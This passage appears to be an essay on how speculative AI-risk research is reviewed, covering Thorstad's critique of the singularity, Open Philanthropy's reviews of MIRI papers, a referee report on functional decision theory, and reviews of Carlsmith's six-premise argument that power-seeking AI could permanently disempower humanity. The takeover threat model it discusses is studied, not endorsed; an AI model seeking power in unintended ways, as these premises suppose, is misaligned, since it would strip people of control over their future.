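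In ordinary peer review, readers see the revised paper but don't learn what the referees objected to. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, they find a signed objection right after the chapter and can judge it themselves, which is useful when specialists disagree so much that an editor's verdict would mean little. But the responses were short: Muehlhauser and Salamon had 26 pages for their chapter, and Hanson had at most two for his reply. The critic also has the last word, so readers don't learn whether the author had an answer. In the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Chalmers replied last, and readers couldn't tell which critics he had satisfied.

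The overview also distinguished Good's argument from one that supporters often conflate with it, which the editors call the Argument from Acceleration. Its premises are that technological progress has been speeding up for a long time and that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for some decades. Its conclusion is that a radical change is coming. Chalmers's premises don't require this trend. Theodore Modis attacked the singularity in a chapter that critics of acceleration still cite to argue that fast growth tends to flatten out.

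### Thorstad on growth

The philosopher David Thorstad, who cites Modis, returned to the weak point in premise 3 fourteen years after Chalmers's article. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he granted that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He doubted that a long period of accelerating growth would then produce machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

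The word "accelerating" covers very different speeds. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, but 20 years if it doubled every two years. Most advocates mean something faster, hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a fixed date. Chalmers described a version in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work as the machines experience it. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the machines now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers said that physics would stop this at some point. In a model that Thorstad takes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

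Thorstad gave five reasons to doubt the singularity hypothesis. The first two are that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving at their usual pace between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put more people and money into research, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. The other three reasons, as Riley Harris summarised them for the Effective Altruism Forum, are that progress may stall if a single essential component is hard to improve, that money, energy and the laws of physics set limits, and that improvements in hardware seem to produce much smaller improvements in intelligence. The number of transistors on the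 best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad then asked whether Chalmers had given enough support for the proportionality assumption to outweigh all this. Chalmers had pointed to Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over the average person in design ability led to the computer. Thorstad objected that such an example shows at most that the assumption holds at one point on the scale, whereas the argument needs it to hold at every point. He added that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent and did not design the first computer. In Bostrom's book, which had been out for ten years by then, Thorstad found that several supposed pieces of evidence merely described a rapid takeoff or restated the hypothesis.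 One of the more promising ones assumed that a constant research effort had kept chips improving, when the effort had grown enormously.

Thorstad uses "extraordinary" to mean improbable before one looks at the evidence. Two readers could agree about every line of Chalmers's article and still disagree about the singularity because they started from different probabilities. If a piece of evidence is 20 times as likely to appear when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, a reader who began at 10% should move to about 69%, but one who began at 1% should move only to about 17%.

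Thorstad's starting point is low largely because his version of the hypothesis requires such fast growth. He gives a thousandfold increase in 20 years as an example of growth too slow for most advocates, but 20 years is well within Chalmers's "within decades". Thorstad's case is therefore stronger against an explosion lasting months than against the slower one Chalmers defended. Chalmers's version still requires growth to continue for a long time, however, and he offers little evidence that it would.

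The most technical of several replies under Harris's summary was that diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion, because growth in standard economic models can be hyperbolic even though ideas get harder to find. As an invented example, suppose that whenever technology becomes four times as good, a fixed number of researchers would improve it at only half the previous percentage rate. If the richer economy can then pay for four times as many AI researchers, and progress rises in proportion to their number, the rate doubles. If it can pay for only twice as many, the rate stays the same. The falling productivity of drug and chip research is evidence only about how much progress slows for a fixed number of researchers, not about how many more the economy can pay for.

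A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad treated diminishing returns as one reason for doubt, not a decisive one, and that advocates could overcome it with a strong enough argument. The defender added that the paper was about a technological singularity, and that anyone who wanted to discuss an economic one should publish in a leading economics journal or defer to the literature. Someone objected that economists would probably reject the premise as crazy, and that it would be better to start by talking to them. Submitting the model to a journal might well improve it, but the defender's advice to do so did not identify a flaw in it.

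Another commenter could not see what evidence Thorstad would accept short of an intelligence explosion. His own argument suggests some, because one of his main reasons for doubt would no longer apply if AI systems did much of the research on AI and each gain stopped requiring more effort than the last.

### Eighty-one reviewed papers

Thorstad's article is also one of the few praised in a survey of peer-reviewed work on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. For the survey, *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, on 27 September 2024. They looked for papers that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that discussed rogue or uncontrollable AI. They found 233 entries, or 188 without duplicates, and narrowed these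 to 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper and recorded how it defined AI and risk, how it handled time and probability, and which social and material conditions it discussed.

They had expected the databases' standards to ensure careful argument, but the results disappointed them. Many papers moved from discussing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence without defining the latter. A considerable share invoked consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often assuming that machines would simply acquire them. One author thought that an AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Estimates of probabilities and dates were very common, and another author argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none of the papers considered the chips, money, data centres and politics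 on which any future AI would depend. Thorstad and an article comparing superintelligence to the corporate economy were exceptions.

Publication is an imperfect filter, because a paper on AI risk can pass peer review with its central term undefined, a flaw a referee can spot without knowing anything about the future. But the survey cannot show how well the filter works, because Bareis and colleagues report their findings as "many" or "a considerable proportion" of papers, without counts, and they examined no rejected manuscripts or forum posts for comparison. Unreviewed writing on the subject may be much worse, or about the same. They also note that critics seem to publish in places their databases do not cover, so the survey gives an incomplete view of the field.

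Their paper ends with questions for readers of such work, the nearest thing so far to a checklist for referees of speculative papers. It asks by what criteria AI is supposed to turn into general intelligence, whether growth is linear or exponential, and whether the authors have an interest in drawing attention to the subject. A referee could use all three. The list does not cover whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and the paper reports no test of whether the list helps anyone find errors.

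### Holding the critics to the same standard

Some of Bareis and colleagues' demands suit only certain papers. A forecast that AI will escape control by 2100 should account for where the chips will come from. But many papers address a conditional question, such as whether people could control a superintelligence if somebody built one. One article in their sample uses computability theory to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence, and the supply of chips has no bearing on whether its proof is valid. Bareis and colleagues also complain that numbers give guesses an "aura of perceived objectivity", which is sometimes true. Yet readers can dispute an estimate of 5% more easily than "a significant chance".

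Their own paper has faults of the kind they criticise. They claim that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. They cite no source for this, and in the same sentence they describe Andreessen as an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop faster. They say that talk of a sudden takeoff has psychological effects, but they did not measure any. They set out to assess peer-reviewed literature, but cite two unreviewed texts from MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, among their findings. They also call AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, "Aleph Alpha", which is the name of a German AI company. The journal accepted the paper about three months after submission. These faults do not overturn the main finding, and the wrong name is trivial, but the paper passed peer review with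 all of them.

In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a conference paper also released as a preprint in February 2026, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba describes speculation about AI as full of vagueness and unfounded assertion, and traces it to science fiction, religious longing and the interests of the technology industry. He makes some good points, including that Bostrom explains how a superintelligent program might take over the world but treats the possibility of such a program as too obvious to need an explanation. Another is that writers on AI ethics tend to assume that human interests are compatible, even though people constantly fight over them.

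Other parts of the paper do not meet Grba's own standard. He suggests that a taste for science fiction may be a sign of emotional insensitivity among scientists and engineers, and calls the hope of superintelligence an infantile fantasy. Neither remark bears on whether a premise is false. He also objects that a program would have no reason to make domination its ultimate goal. But the usual worry is that it would seek power as a means to some other goal, and Grba describes a danger of this kind when discussing the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

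In an online exchange in 2025, supporters complained that academics wrongly dismiss philosophical arguments about extinction from AI as unscientific, and compared this with the early reception of quantum physics. Critics replied that academics had developed quantum physics themselves and accepted it because experiments supported it. One critic said that he had looked at the arguments for doom extensively and found them very weak, and that people rejected them for that reason, no matter who made them.

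The critics were right about quantum physics, but experimental confirmation is too strict a test for an argument about machines that do not exist. Academic journals have not applied it consistently either. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a 59-page paper by Chalmers arguing for a singularity, and *Philosophical Studies* published a 25-page paper by Thorstad arguing against one, though neither had run an experiment.

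## Academic reviewers on MIRI's theory papers and Carlsmith's risk report

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky argued that donors should not support the Singularity Institute. Four years later he was executive director of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and had to help decide whether to fund the same institute, by then called MIRI. MIRI had switched to full-time technical research in 2013, so specialists now had theorems to check. But its research didn't fit neatly into any academic subject, and few people were clearly qualified to judge it. Open Philanthropy therefore commissioned its own reviews of MIRI's papers from academics, without involving a journal.

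### Who reviewed what

MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, because a large grant would have paid for more people like them. This also avoided older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Each written paper had two reviewers from among the four.

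Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student. A paper on automated proof had only one outside reviewer because people with the right background were hard to find. No outsider reviewed the fifth result, on "logical induction", because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential for the time being.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five reviews by academics and four by advisers. The academics judged whether a paper was new, sound and clear, how long a competent person would need to get the same results, and whether it improved understanding of how to reason with limited computing power. The advisers judged whether the problem mattered for the safety of future AI. A journal's decision usually combines such judgments, but here readers can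 compare them.

### Correct, difficult and important

The outside reviewers most liked a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about programs that check proofs about programs like themselves. Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe, and the new version must do the same for its successor. Gödel's theorems seem to rule this out, because a sufficiently powerful and consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar used a series of levels, in which a version that can survive n rounds of checking approves one that can survive n − 1. More levels require a stronger mathematical assumption at the start.

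The outside reviewer called this an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also noticed that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. Non-experts might easily miss a second gap. The authors had described a proof system inside the logic but did not seem to have built the program that would check proofs there.

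One adviser thought this paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it less promising than usual as safety research. The adviser expected future AI systems to use logic when it was useful, but not to reason mainly by proving theorems. The paper had already been accepted into the proceedings of a specialist conference, but Open Philanthropy could learn nothing from that about whether the problem would ever arise.

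The second paper, *Inductive Coherence*, was about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. For example, nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of π, so it seems sensible to say it has about a one in ten chance of being 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit is already fixed and so the probability must be 0 or 1. The paper defined a standard that a method for assigning such probabilities should meet as it runs for longer, and proved that some method meets it.

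Neither academic disputed the theorems. One said they seemed correct but saw little use for them, because the method's running time is double-exponential in n, which measures how far the method has progressed. If it took 2 to the power of 2^n steps, it would need about four billion steps at n = 5 and about 10^77 at n = 8. This reviewer also suspected that nobody could work out how close an early answer was to the final one. The other academic wanted a natural example in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not, and said the importance of the result was largely subjective.

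Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness. He had a reasonable answer on speed, explaining in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) that existing ideals of perfect reasoning cannot be computed at all, so a method that a computer could finish in principle was progress. He and the reviewer could both be right about the same theorem, because the reviewer was judging it as a tool for making decisions and Soares was defending it as an early step towards a theory.

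### A gap in a proof

The reviewers disagreed most about the third paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. It is about a program that learns to make predictions when the correct answers arrive late, as they do when it predicts the results of long computations. The first academic found several gaps in the proof of a step that the main theorem depends on, and wrote that nobody could establish the validity of the results as they stood. This reviewer suspected that the authors could repair the proof with considerable effort.

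One gap came from applying an inequality that holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, when the paper's threshold was random. The chance that a die shows at least 5 is one in three, but the chance that it shows at least whatever number it shows is 100%. Someone who rolls a 5 and puts it into the formula for a fixed threshold would wrongly get one in three for the second probability.

The second academic also doubted that all the arguments were rigorous, but pointed to different passages. The adviser whose review is public found the technical quality reasonable and reported no gap. So one of the three published reviews identified this problem, which is about what we would expect from the planted-error experiments. The academics also disagreed about how original the paper was. The second knew of no other work on unbounded delays, but the first listed nine earlier works and said that two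 groups of authors had already allowed for such delays. The first thought an expcould reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write them up correctly, while the second estimated a day or two for a competent graduate student.

Before the reviews, Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. Afterwards he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". His co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications, and the authors updated their preprint. Soares said the clarifications confirmed two of the assumptions the reviewer had questioned. His reply did not mention the random threshold. Another complaint was that the authors had ignored the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares answered that the paper itself constructs an example in which that method fails.

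He also objected that neither of these two papers was very interesting alone. One gave a way to respect logical relations between statements, and the other gave a way to learn from patterns. The surprise was that the obvious methods for doing each were hard to combine. An adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* noticed this and thought it might be more interesting than the paper. Reviewers who assess one manuscript at a time can easily miss such a point, although the authors could have explained it in the papers.

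### What the funder did with the reviews

Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for the paper on self-checking programs. An unpublished draft by Vadim Kosoy received very mixed reviews. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. That judgement, which nobody could have reached by checking the proofs, has mattered more than any gap in them.

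Soares thought the advisers disagreed with MIRI about two things outside the papers. MIRI was more pessimistic than they were about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI was developed first. If he was right, better proofs would have done little to persuade the advisers.

MIRI had also warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed whether or not it had made progress. For the paper on delayed answers, Soares put the chance of a "good" verdict from an academic at 8%. Suppose a paper that made real progress had that chance, and a paper that made none was certain to get an unfavourable review. Such a review should then reduce the odds that the paper had made progress by only 8%. The warning makes the reviews less damaging to MIRI, but MIRI could also have used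 it to discount almost any unfavourable verdict. Open Philanthropy saw this difficulty and found no compelling alternative.

In the end, Open Philanthropy refused MIRI a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant so far. The reasons included MIRI's early work explaining the problem of giving AI the right values, the small number of people working on such risks, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also admitted that it might have misjudged the research. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems for longest, tended to be the most optimistic. He may have understood the work better than the others, but people who see little promise in a subject rarely spend years on it, so his optimism is weaker evidence than it seems.

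Logical induction, which combined the aims of the two papers on mathematical uncertainty, changed the decision a year later. It treats probabilities as betting prices and adjusts them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Open Philanthropy (2017) received a very positive review of it from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding by others in the field. Open Philanthropy then granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

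The review was a main reason for the increase, but not the only one. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had made more grants in the area and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it found it more credible that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. A funder can act on such a chance while thinking that the research will probably fail. However, Open Philanthropy had previously looked for an equally distinguished enthusiast and found none, and an enthusiastic answer is weaker evidence when it follows a search than when it comes from the first person asked. Funding continued at a similar level. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records $2,652,500 over two years.

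### Functional decision theory

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky also sent a philosophy journal their paper *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposed a new rule for rational choice. Under causal decision theory, the most popular existing rule, you compare what each available act would cause. Under functional decision theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

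Take a blackmailer who can ruin you at a cost of $100,000 and demands $50,000 to keep quiet. Suppose the blackmailer is good at predicting people, and threatens 99% of those who would pay but only 1% of those who would refuse. You have just received the threat. By causal decision theory you should pay, because paying costs $50,000 and refusing costs $100,000. By functional decision theory you should ask which answer would be the better output for your procedure, including its effect on the blackmailer's prediction:

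- If the output is "pay", the expected loss is 0.99 × $50,000, or $49,500.
- If the output is "refuse", the expected loss is 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000.

A person who is blackmailed should refuse, even after the threat has arrived. People who refuse usually do better over their lives because blackmailers usually leave them alone.

### Schwarz's referee report

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper. In 2018 he published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*, because the authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why philosophers had not taken up their theory. He says he recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems.

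Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong, and calls its advice in cases like this "insane". That advice is harder to accept in his version of the example than in the one above, because the blackmailer asks for only $1. If the blackmailer threatens one in a million of those who would refuse, the expected loss from a policy of refusing is 10 cents, against 99 cents for paying. According to the theory, the one person in a million who is threatened should therefore accept ruin to save a dollar. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to escape the threat. But he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. He did not reject the paper for its conclusion, and he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads in journals either.

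He asked for a significant point, clear writing, an accurate account of earlier work and coherent arguments, and he thought the paper met only the first standard. One of his complaints was that the authors switched between asking what would happen if you refused and what would happen if the theory recommended refusing. The answers differ in the blackmail case, because most of the benefit of refusing comes from situations in which nobody threatens you and you have nothing to refuse. Luke Muehlhauser had found a similar fault in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where Yudkowsky used one word for two kinds of extrapolation.

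A deeper problem is that the theory asks you to imagine something mathematically false. A decision procedure is like a mathematical function, so its output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If it in fact outputs "pay", imagining that it outputs "refuse" is like imagining that 7 is even. Mathematicians do suppose false things in order to refute them, but they accept any consequence that follows, including a contradiction. If every consequence follows from a false supposition, the theory can recommend anything. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general way to calculate what would follow, and treated this as the main open question. Schwarz wanted much more detail, including whether changing the procedure's output for one problem would change its output for others.

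He also disputed the claim that people who follow the theory do better. They meet fewer blackmailers, but once they are threatened, they lose more than people who pay. The two sides disagree partly about which comparison counts, so the authors could not use their own as neutral evidence. Schwarz also complained that they had misdescribed the rival theories and not mentioned similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier.

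### The replies

Some readers of Schwarz's post argued that his examples were impossible because a perfect predictor would never blackmail someone who was going to refuse. He answered that his predictors sometimes made mistakes. Another reply, which a commenter copied from Less Wrong, was that the person receiving the threat might be only a hypothetical version of you in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz said he was sure that he was real, and he saw no argument for drawing conclusions about rational choice from the hypothetical case.

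In 2022 a commenter named James pointed out that functional decision theory does recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. In the example above, if the blackmailer wrongly threatens 1% of refusers and asks for $1, refusing has an expected loss of $1,000, while paying has an expected loss of less than $1. Schwarz agreed that the answer depends on how fallible the blackmailer is, but said his objection needs only one possible case in which the theory does not recommend paying. His post now describes the blackmailer as "extremely reliable", but those words don't appear where James quotes it. Schwarz may have added them in response to James, and if so, a reader's comment improved the referee's argument.

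Another commenter raised a further problem for causal decision theory. Schwarz had written that problems like these practically never arise in our world. The commenter described three identical autopilots that control an aircraft by majority vote. Schwarz changed the autopilots to human pilots with the same information, who vote on whether to continue or divert. Each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which may be a sign that something is wrong and that diverting is safer. A pilot who considers only what their own vote can change may therefore vote to divert, and if all three reason this way, the plane diverts every time. Schwarz called the case perplexing at first glance and admitted that it was "relatively easy to set up".

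Referee reports normally stay in an editor's files, where nobody can correct them and outsiders cannot learn from them, but later critics have cited Schwarz's. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill complains that academics had said little in public about a theory many rationalists take very seriously, and cites Schwarz as the one exception. Another critic, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, quotes Schwarz on whether causal decision theory also requires impossible suppositions.

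### The related paper that got in

In May 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most selective in the subject, published a defence of the same theory, functional decision theory. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) say that causal decision theory faces counterexamples, as does its main rival, evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. They add new counterexamples, including a case in which the best act looks worse by causal reasoning whatever the state of the world. They present functional decision theory as a solution to both theories' problems.

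The acceptance makes it hard to argue that academic philosophy simply excludes the thesis. Presentation probably helped, since Levinstein is an academic philosopher and the accepted paper starts from a dispute philosophers already had. Its argument also differed from the other paper's, because the new counterexamples could interest a referee who rejected the theory. The journal did not publish its referees' reports, so outsiders cannot tell how much each difference mattered. Chance may have mattered too, because different referees might have reached another verdict on either paper.

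The missing account of impossible suppositions does not seem to have been decisive for publication. Two years after the acceptance, Schwarz still described the theory as "only a sketch" and said that nobody had formulated it as precisely as its rivals. A reader who relied on publication to decide which theories to take seriously would have ignored functional decision theory in 2019 and taken it seriously in 2020, although its main open question had not changed.

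### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, used probabilities to set out the case that AI could take power from humanity. He circulated a draft of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes its core as a six-premise argument about catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

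1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are very capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the effects of gaining power (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
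5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. The loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. As with Chalmers's numbered argument, a critic of the list has to say which step fails. The critic also has to say how far off that step's probability is, so two people who accept every premise as possible can still find out where they disagree.

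Open Philanthropy solicited reviews of Carlsmith's report from people with very different views. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* links to them, with his responses, and summarises each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. The reviewers included Soares, Levinstein, the philosopher of physics David Wallace, and David Thorstad, who later published the case against the singularity hypothesis. Two of the twelve original and later reviewers stayed anonymous, and an academic economist sent a review but declined to make it public. In 2023, Carlsmith added reviews by superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

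Thorstad's overall probability was 0.00002%, or one in five million, while Soares's was more than 77%, nearly four million times as high. Their average depends heavily on the method used. The ordinary average is about 38%, but the geometric mean, which averages their orders of magnitude, is about 0.04%.

### What an acceptance would have hidden

Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes the report as clear, extensive and well reasoned, but its estimate as much too low. A referee with his opinion could recommend publication without thinking that readers should believe the number. If a journal had accepted the report, its readers would have seen Carlsmith's 5% estimate and learned only that some referees thought the paper worth publishing.

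The public reviews also show where Soares departed from Carlsmith. Soares gave 85% to the first premise, 95% to something close to the third, and 95% to catastrophe if people then used misaligned systems, which multiply to about 77%. He expected governments and companies to respond badly even if they got a warning, so the later steps lowered his estimate only slightly. A critic who wants to change his mind should therefore focus more on how hard it is to make AI safe than on when it will arrive.

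Soares also objected to breaking the prediction into a list of premises, because people may give each one a cautious probability and end up with a total that is far too low. Six premises at 61% each give about 5%, while six at 90% give 53%. He thought Carlsmith should also have listed everything that must go right for humanity to survive. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, similarly worried that the framing led people towards low estimates. But a long list of things that must go right can also make survival look too unlikely. The best check is to estimate the risk with both lists and explain any difference.

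About a year after the draft, Carlsmith raised his own estimate from 5% to more than 10%. He cannot simply have followed the reviews, because they pointed in both directions. The doubling is tiny compared with the gap between the reviewers' estimates, and it may not affect whether someone should act, though the gap can. A precaution that would prevent the catastrophe and costs a hundredth of the catastrophe's damage is worth taking at 5%, 10% or Soares's figure, but not at Thorstad's. An official who adopted 5% because experts had reviewed it would hide the disagreement that should decide the question.

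Signed reviews have weaknesses. Reviewers may soften criticism of a colleague or a possible funder, and those who dislike public argument may stay out, as the economist partly did. Here the funder also employed the author and invited the reviewers. Signing may not help reviewers find mistakes either, since those who signed their reports in the medical experiment with planted weaknesses did not catch significantly more of them. But readers who know that Thorstad wrote one review and Soares another can look up what each has written and take his existing views into account.

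### The Unjournal

The Unjournal runs an ongoing public review service, paying specialists to evaluate research and publishing their evaluations. The paper stays wherever its author posted it, so authors can get outside criticism without needing an editor to accept their work. The Unjournal has evaluated work on forecasting existential risks, a survey of experts on good practice in AI safety, and papers on how risk and AI affect economic growth.

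In April 2026 The Unjournal's team asked for advice on what to do next. Its *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) says that after more than a year of treating AI as a priority, the team had no clear strategy. The team asked which research to evaluate, whether to cover more technical safety work without duplicating venues such as the Alignment Journal, and how to keep up with a field where a review can be useful for only a short time. One possibility was a lighter process in which AI tools extract a paper's claims and map the evidence for each.

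Its test case was *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an October 2025 post by the philosopher Toby Ord. RL is reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards for its answers or actions. Ord argued that this training uses computing power far less efficiently than the earlier stage of learning from large amounts of text, and that it might be near its effective limit. He based his figures on the slopes of published charts that were missing some of the numbers on their axes. A referee could check his figures without having a view on superintelligence, by remeasuring the slopes and testing how much the results change under different assumptions about the missing numbers.

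Six months later nobody had published an independent check of Ord's calculations, according to The Unjournal, though the post had attracted plenty of attention. David Manheim had published a critique, and several groups had reported new results on how such training scales. The team wondered whether it was too late for a quick response, whether to check only Ord's figures or review all the evidence, and whether to involve Ord. Eight people had replied, and the discussion was continuing in writing because nobody had confirmed a call.

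The Unjournal need not wait for a journal's decision, but it still has to choose a paper, find people who can judge it and agree on their task. Public criticism of Ord's post came sooner, though nobody had to repeat his measurements. He has since described his prediction as "appreciable slowing in 2027+", so new AI systems may test it before an evaluation is finished. Remeasuring the charts would still show whether his method works, which matters to anyone who uses it for the next forecast.

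## The paper "Democratising Risk" and unequal scrutiny

Open Philanthropy published most of its reviews of Carlsmith's report, but most informal review leaves no public record. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp described their experience of informal review. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Nick Bostrom directed, and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticised the methods their own field used to study human extinction and other global catastrophes. They released it as a preprint after almost two dozen people had read drafts.

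### What Cremer and Kemp argued

"Democratising Risk" mainly criticised an outlook it called the techno-utopian approach, which it traced to Bostrom's papers of the early 2000s. This outlook combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that people should maximise the total well-being in the universe, partly by bringing more happy people into existence. Strong longtermism is the view that, in some situations, the best choice is the one with the best effects on the far future.

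These views affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that technology could ever provide. Cremer and Kemp point out that, by this definition, people who lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if a nuclear war had killed everyone. Toby Ord instead refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then work out together what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to our potential until somebody says what it is.

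"Democratising Risk" recommends that researchers study the chance of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction. A transhumanist and a climate scientist could then work on the same estimate without agreeing about which future would be best. A reader can accept this proposal whatever they think of utilitarianism.

Cremer and Kemp also thought the field had ignored progress in risk assessment. Climate scientists consider how exposed and vulnerable people are to a hazard and how they might respond to it, while writers on existential risk usually list hazards and ask which could kill everyone. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet may look fairly safe by that test, but temperatures would rise very quickly if a war stopped the spraying. Cremer and Kemp suspected that AI ranked high on these lists partly because writers could tell a more complete story about how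 it might kill everyone.

"Democratising Risk" questions calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous benefits. In its example from Bostrom, there is a 1% chance that 10^54 people will come to exist. Reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is then supposed to be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Multiplying 10^54 × 10^−2 × 10^−20 gives 10^32 lives, but a hundred billion times a billion is only 10^20, which is a trillion times smaller. The mismatch doesn't hurt Bostrom's argument, since the larger number would help it. However, it was still in the paper after all those reviewers had read it.

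A referee could have raised other objections. Cremer and Kemp say that the techno-utopian approach carries an "especially high" risk of doing harm, for example by justifying mass surveillance, but in the same passage they decline to compare it with any alternative. They point out that some of the work dismissing climate change as an existential risk, including a Google Doc, was not peer-reviewed, though their own paper was an unreviewed preprint. They also explain why they think that work asked the wrong question, and this objection would apply even if a journal had published the work.

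### Twenty-eight versions

When the paper came out, Cremer said it was the 28th version and the most emotionally draining paper she and her co-author had ever written. They had chosen about half of their reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. She said many reviewers debated the paper on its merits and improved it, while others accused the pair of bad intentions or a lack of rigour, and some tried to stop them from publishing it.

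According to Cremer, those who tried to stop the paper were often senior scholars in the field and were largely afraid of offending funders. Much of the field's money came from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Cremer and Kemp note that Cremer's institute had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy, and that the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn had co-founded Kemp's. The scholars warned that researchers could lose their funding if they criticised the movement's central figures. Cremer said she and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified, but thought it made the field less free either way. She and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

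Cremer also complained that critical work had to meet an "unbelievably high" burden of proof. As one comparison, she said the field had adopted differential technological development with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. This is the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that the safer ones arrive first. Bostrom had recommended it in 2002 in the transhumanists' own peer-reviewed journal, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

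*Democratising Risk* asks questions about differential development that stricter reviewers might have asked. It asks how anyone can tell, decades ahead, which technologies will turn out to be dangerous, and why it would be easier to speed up and slow down many connected technologies around the world than to ban a few of them. To show that bans can work, Cremer and Kemp cite a 1976 convention against changing the weather in war, which seems to have discouraged further research. This is only one treaty, and the technology had far less money behind it than AI has now, but advocates of differential development had no stronger evidence that their policy was feasible.

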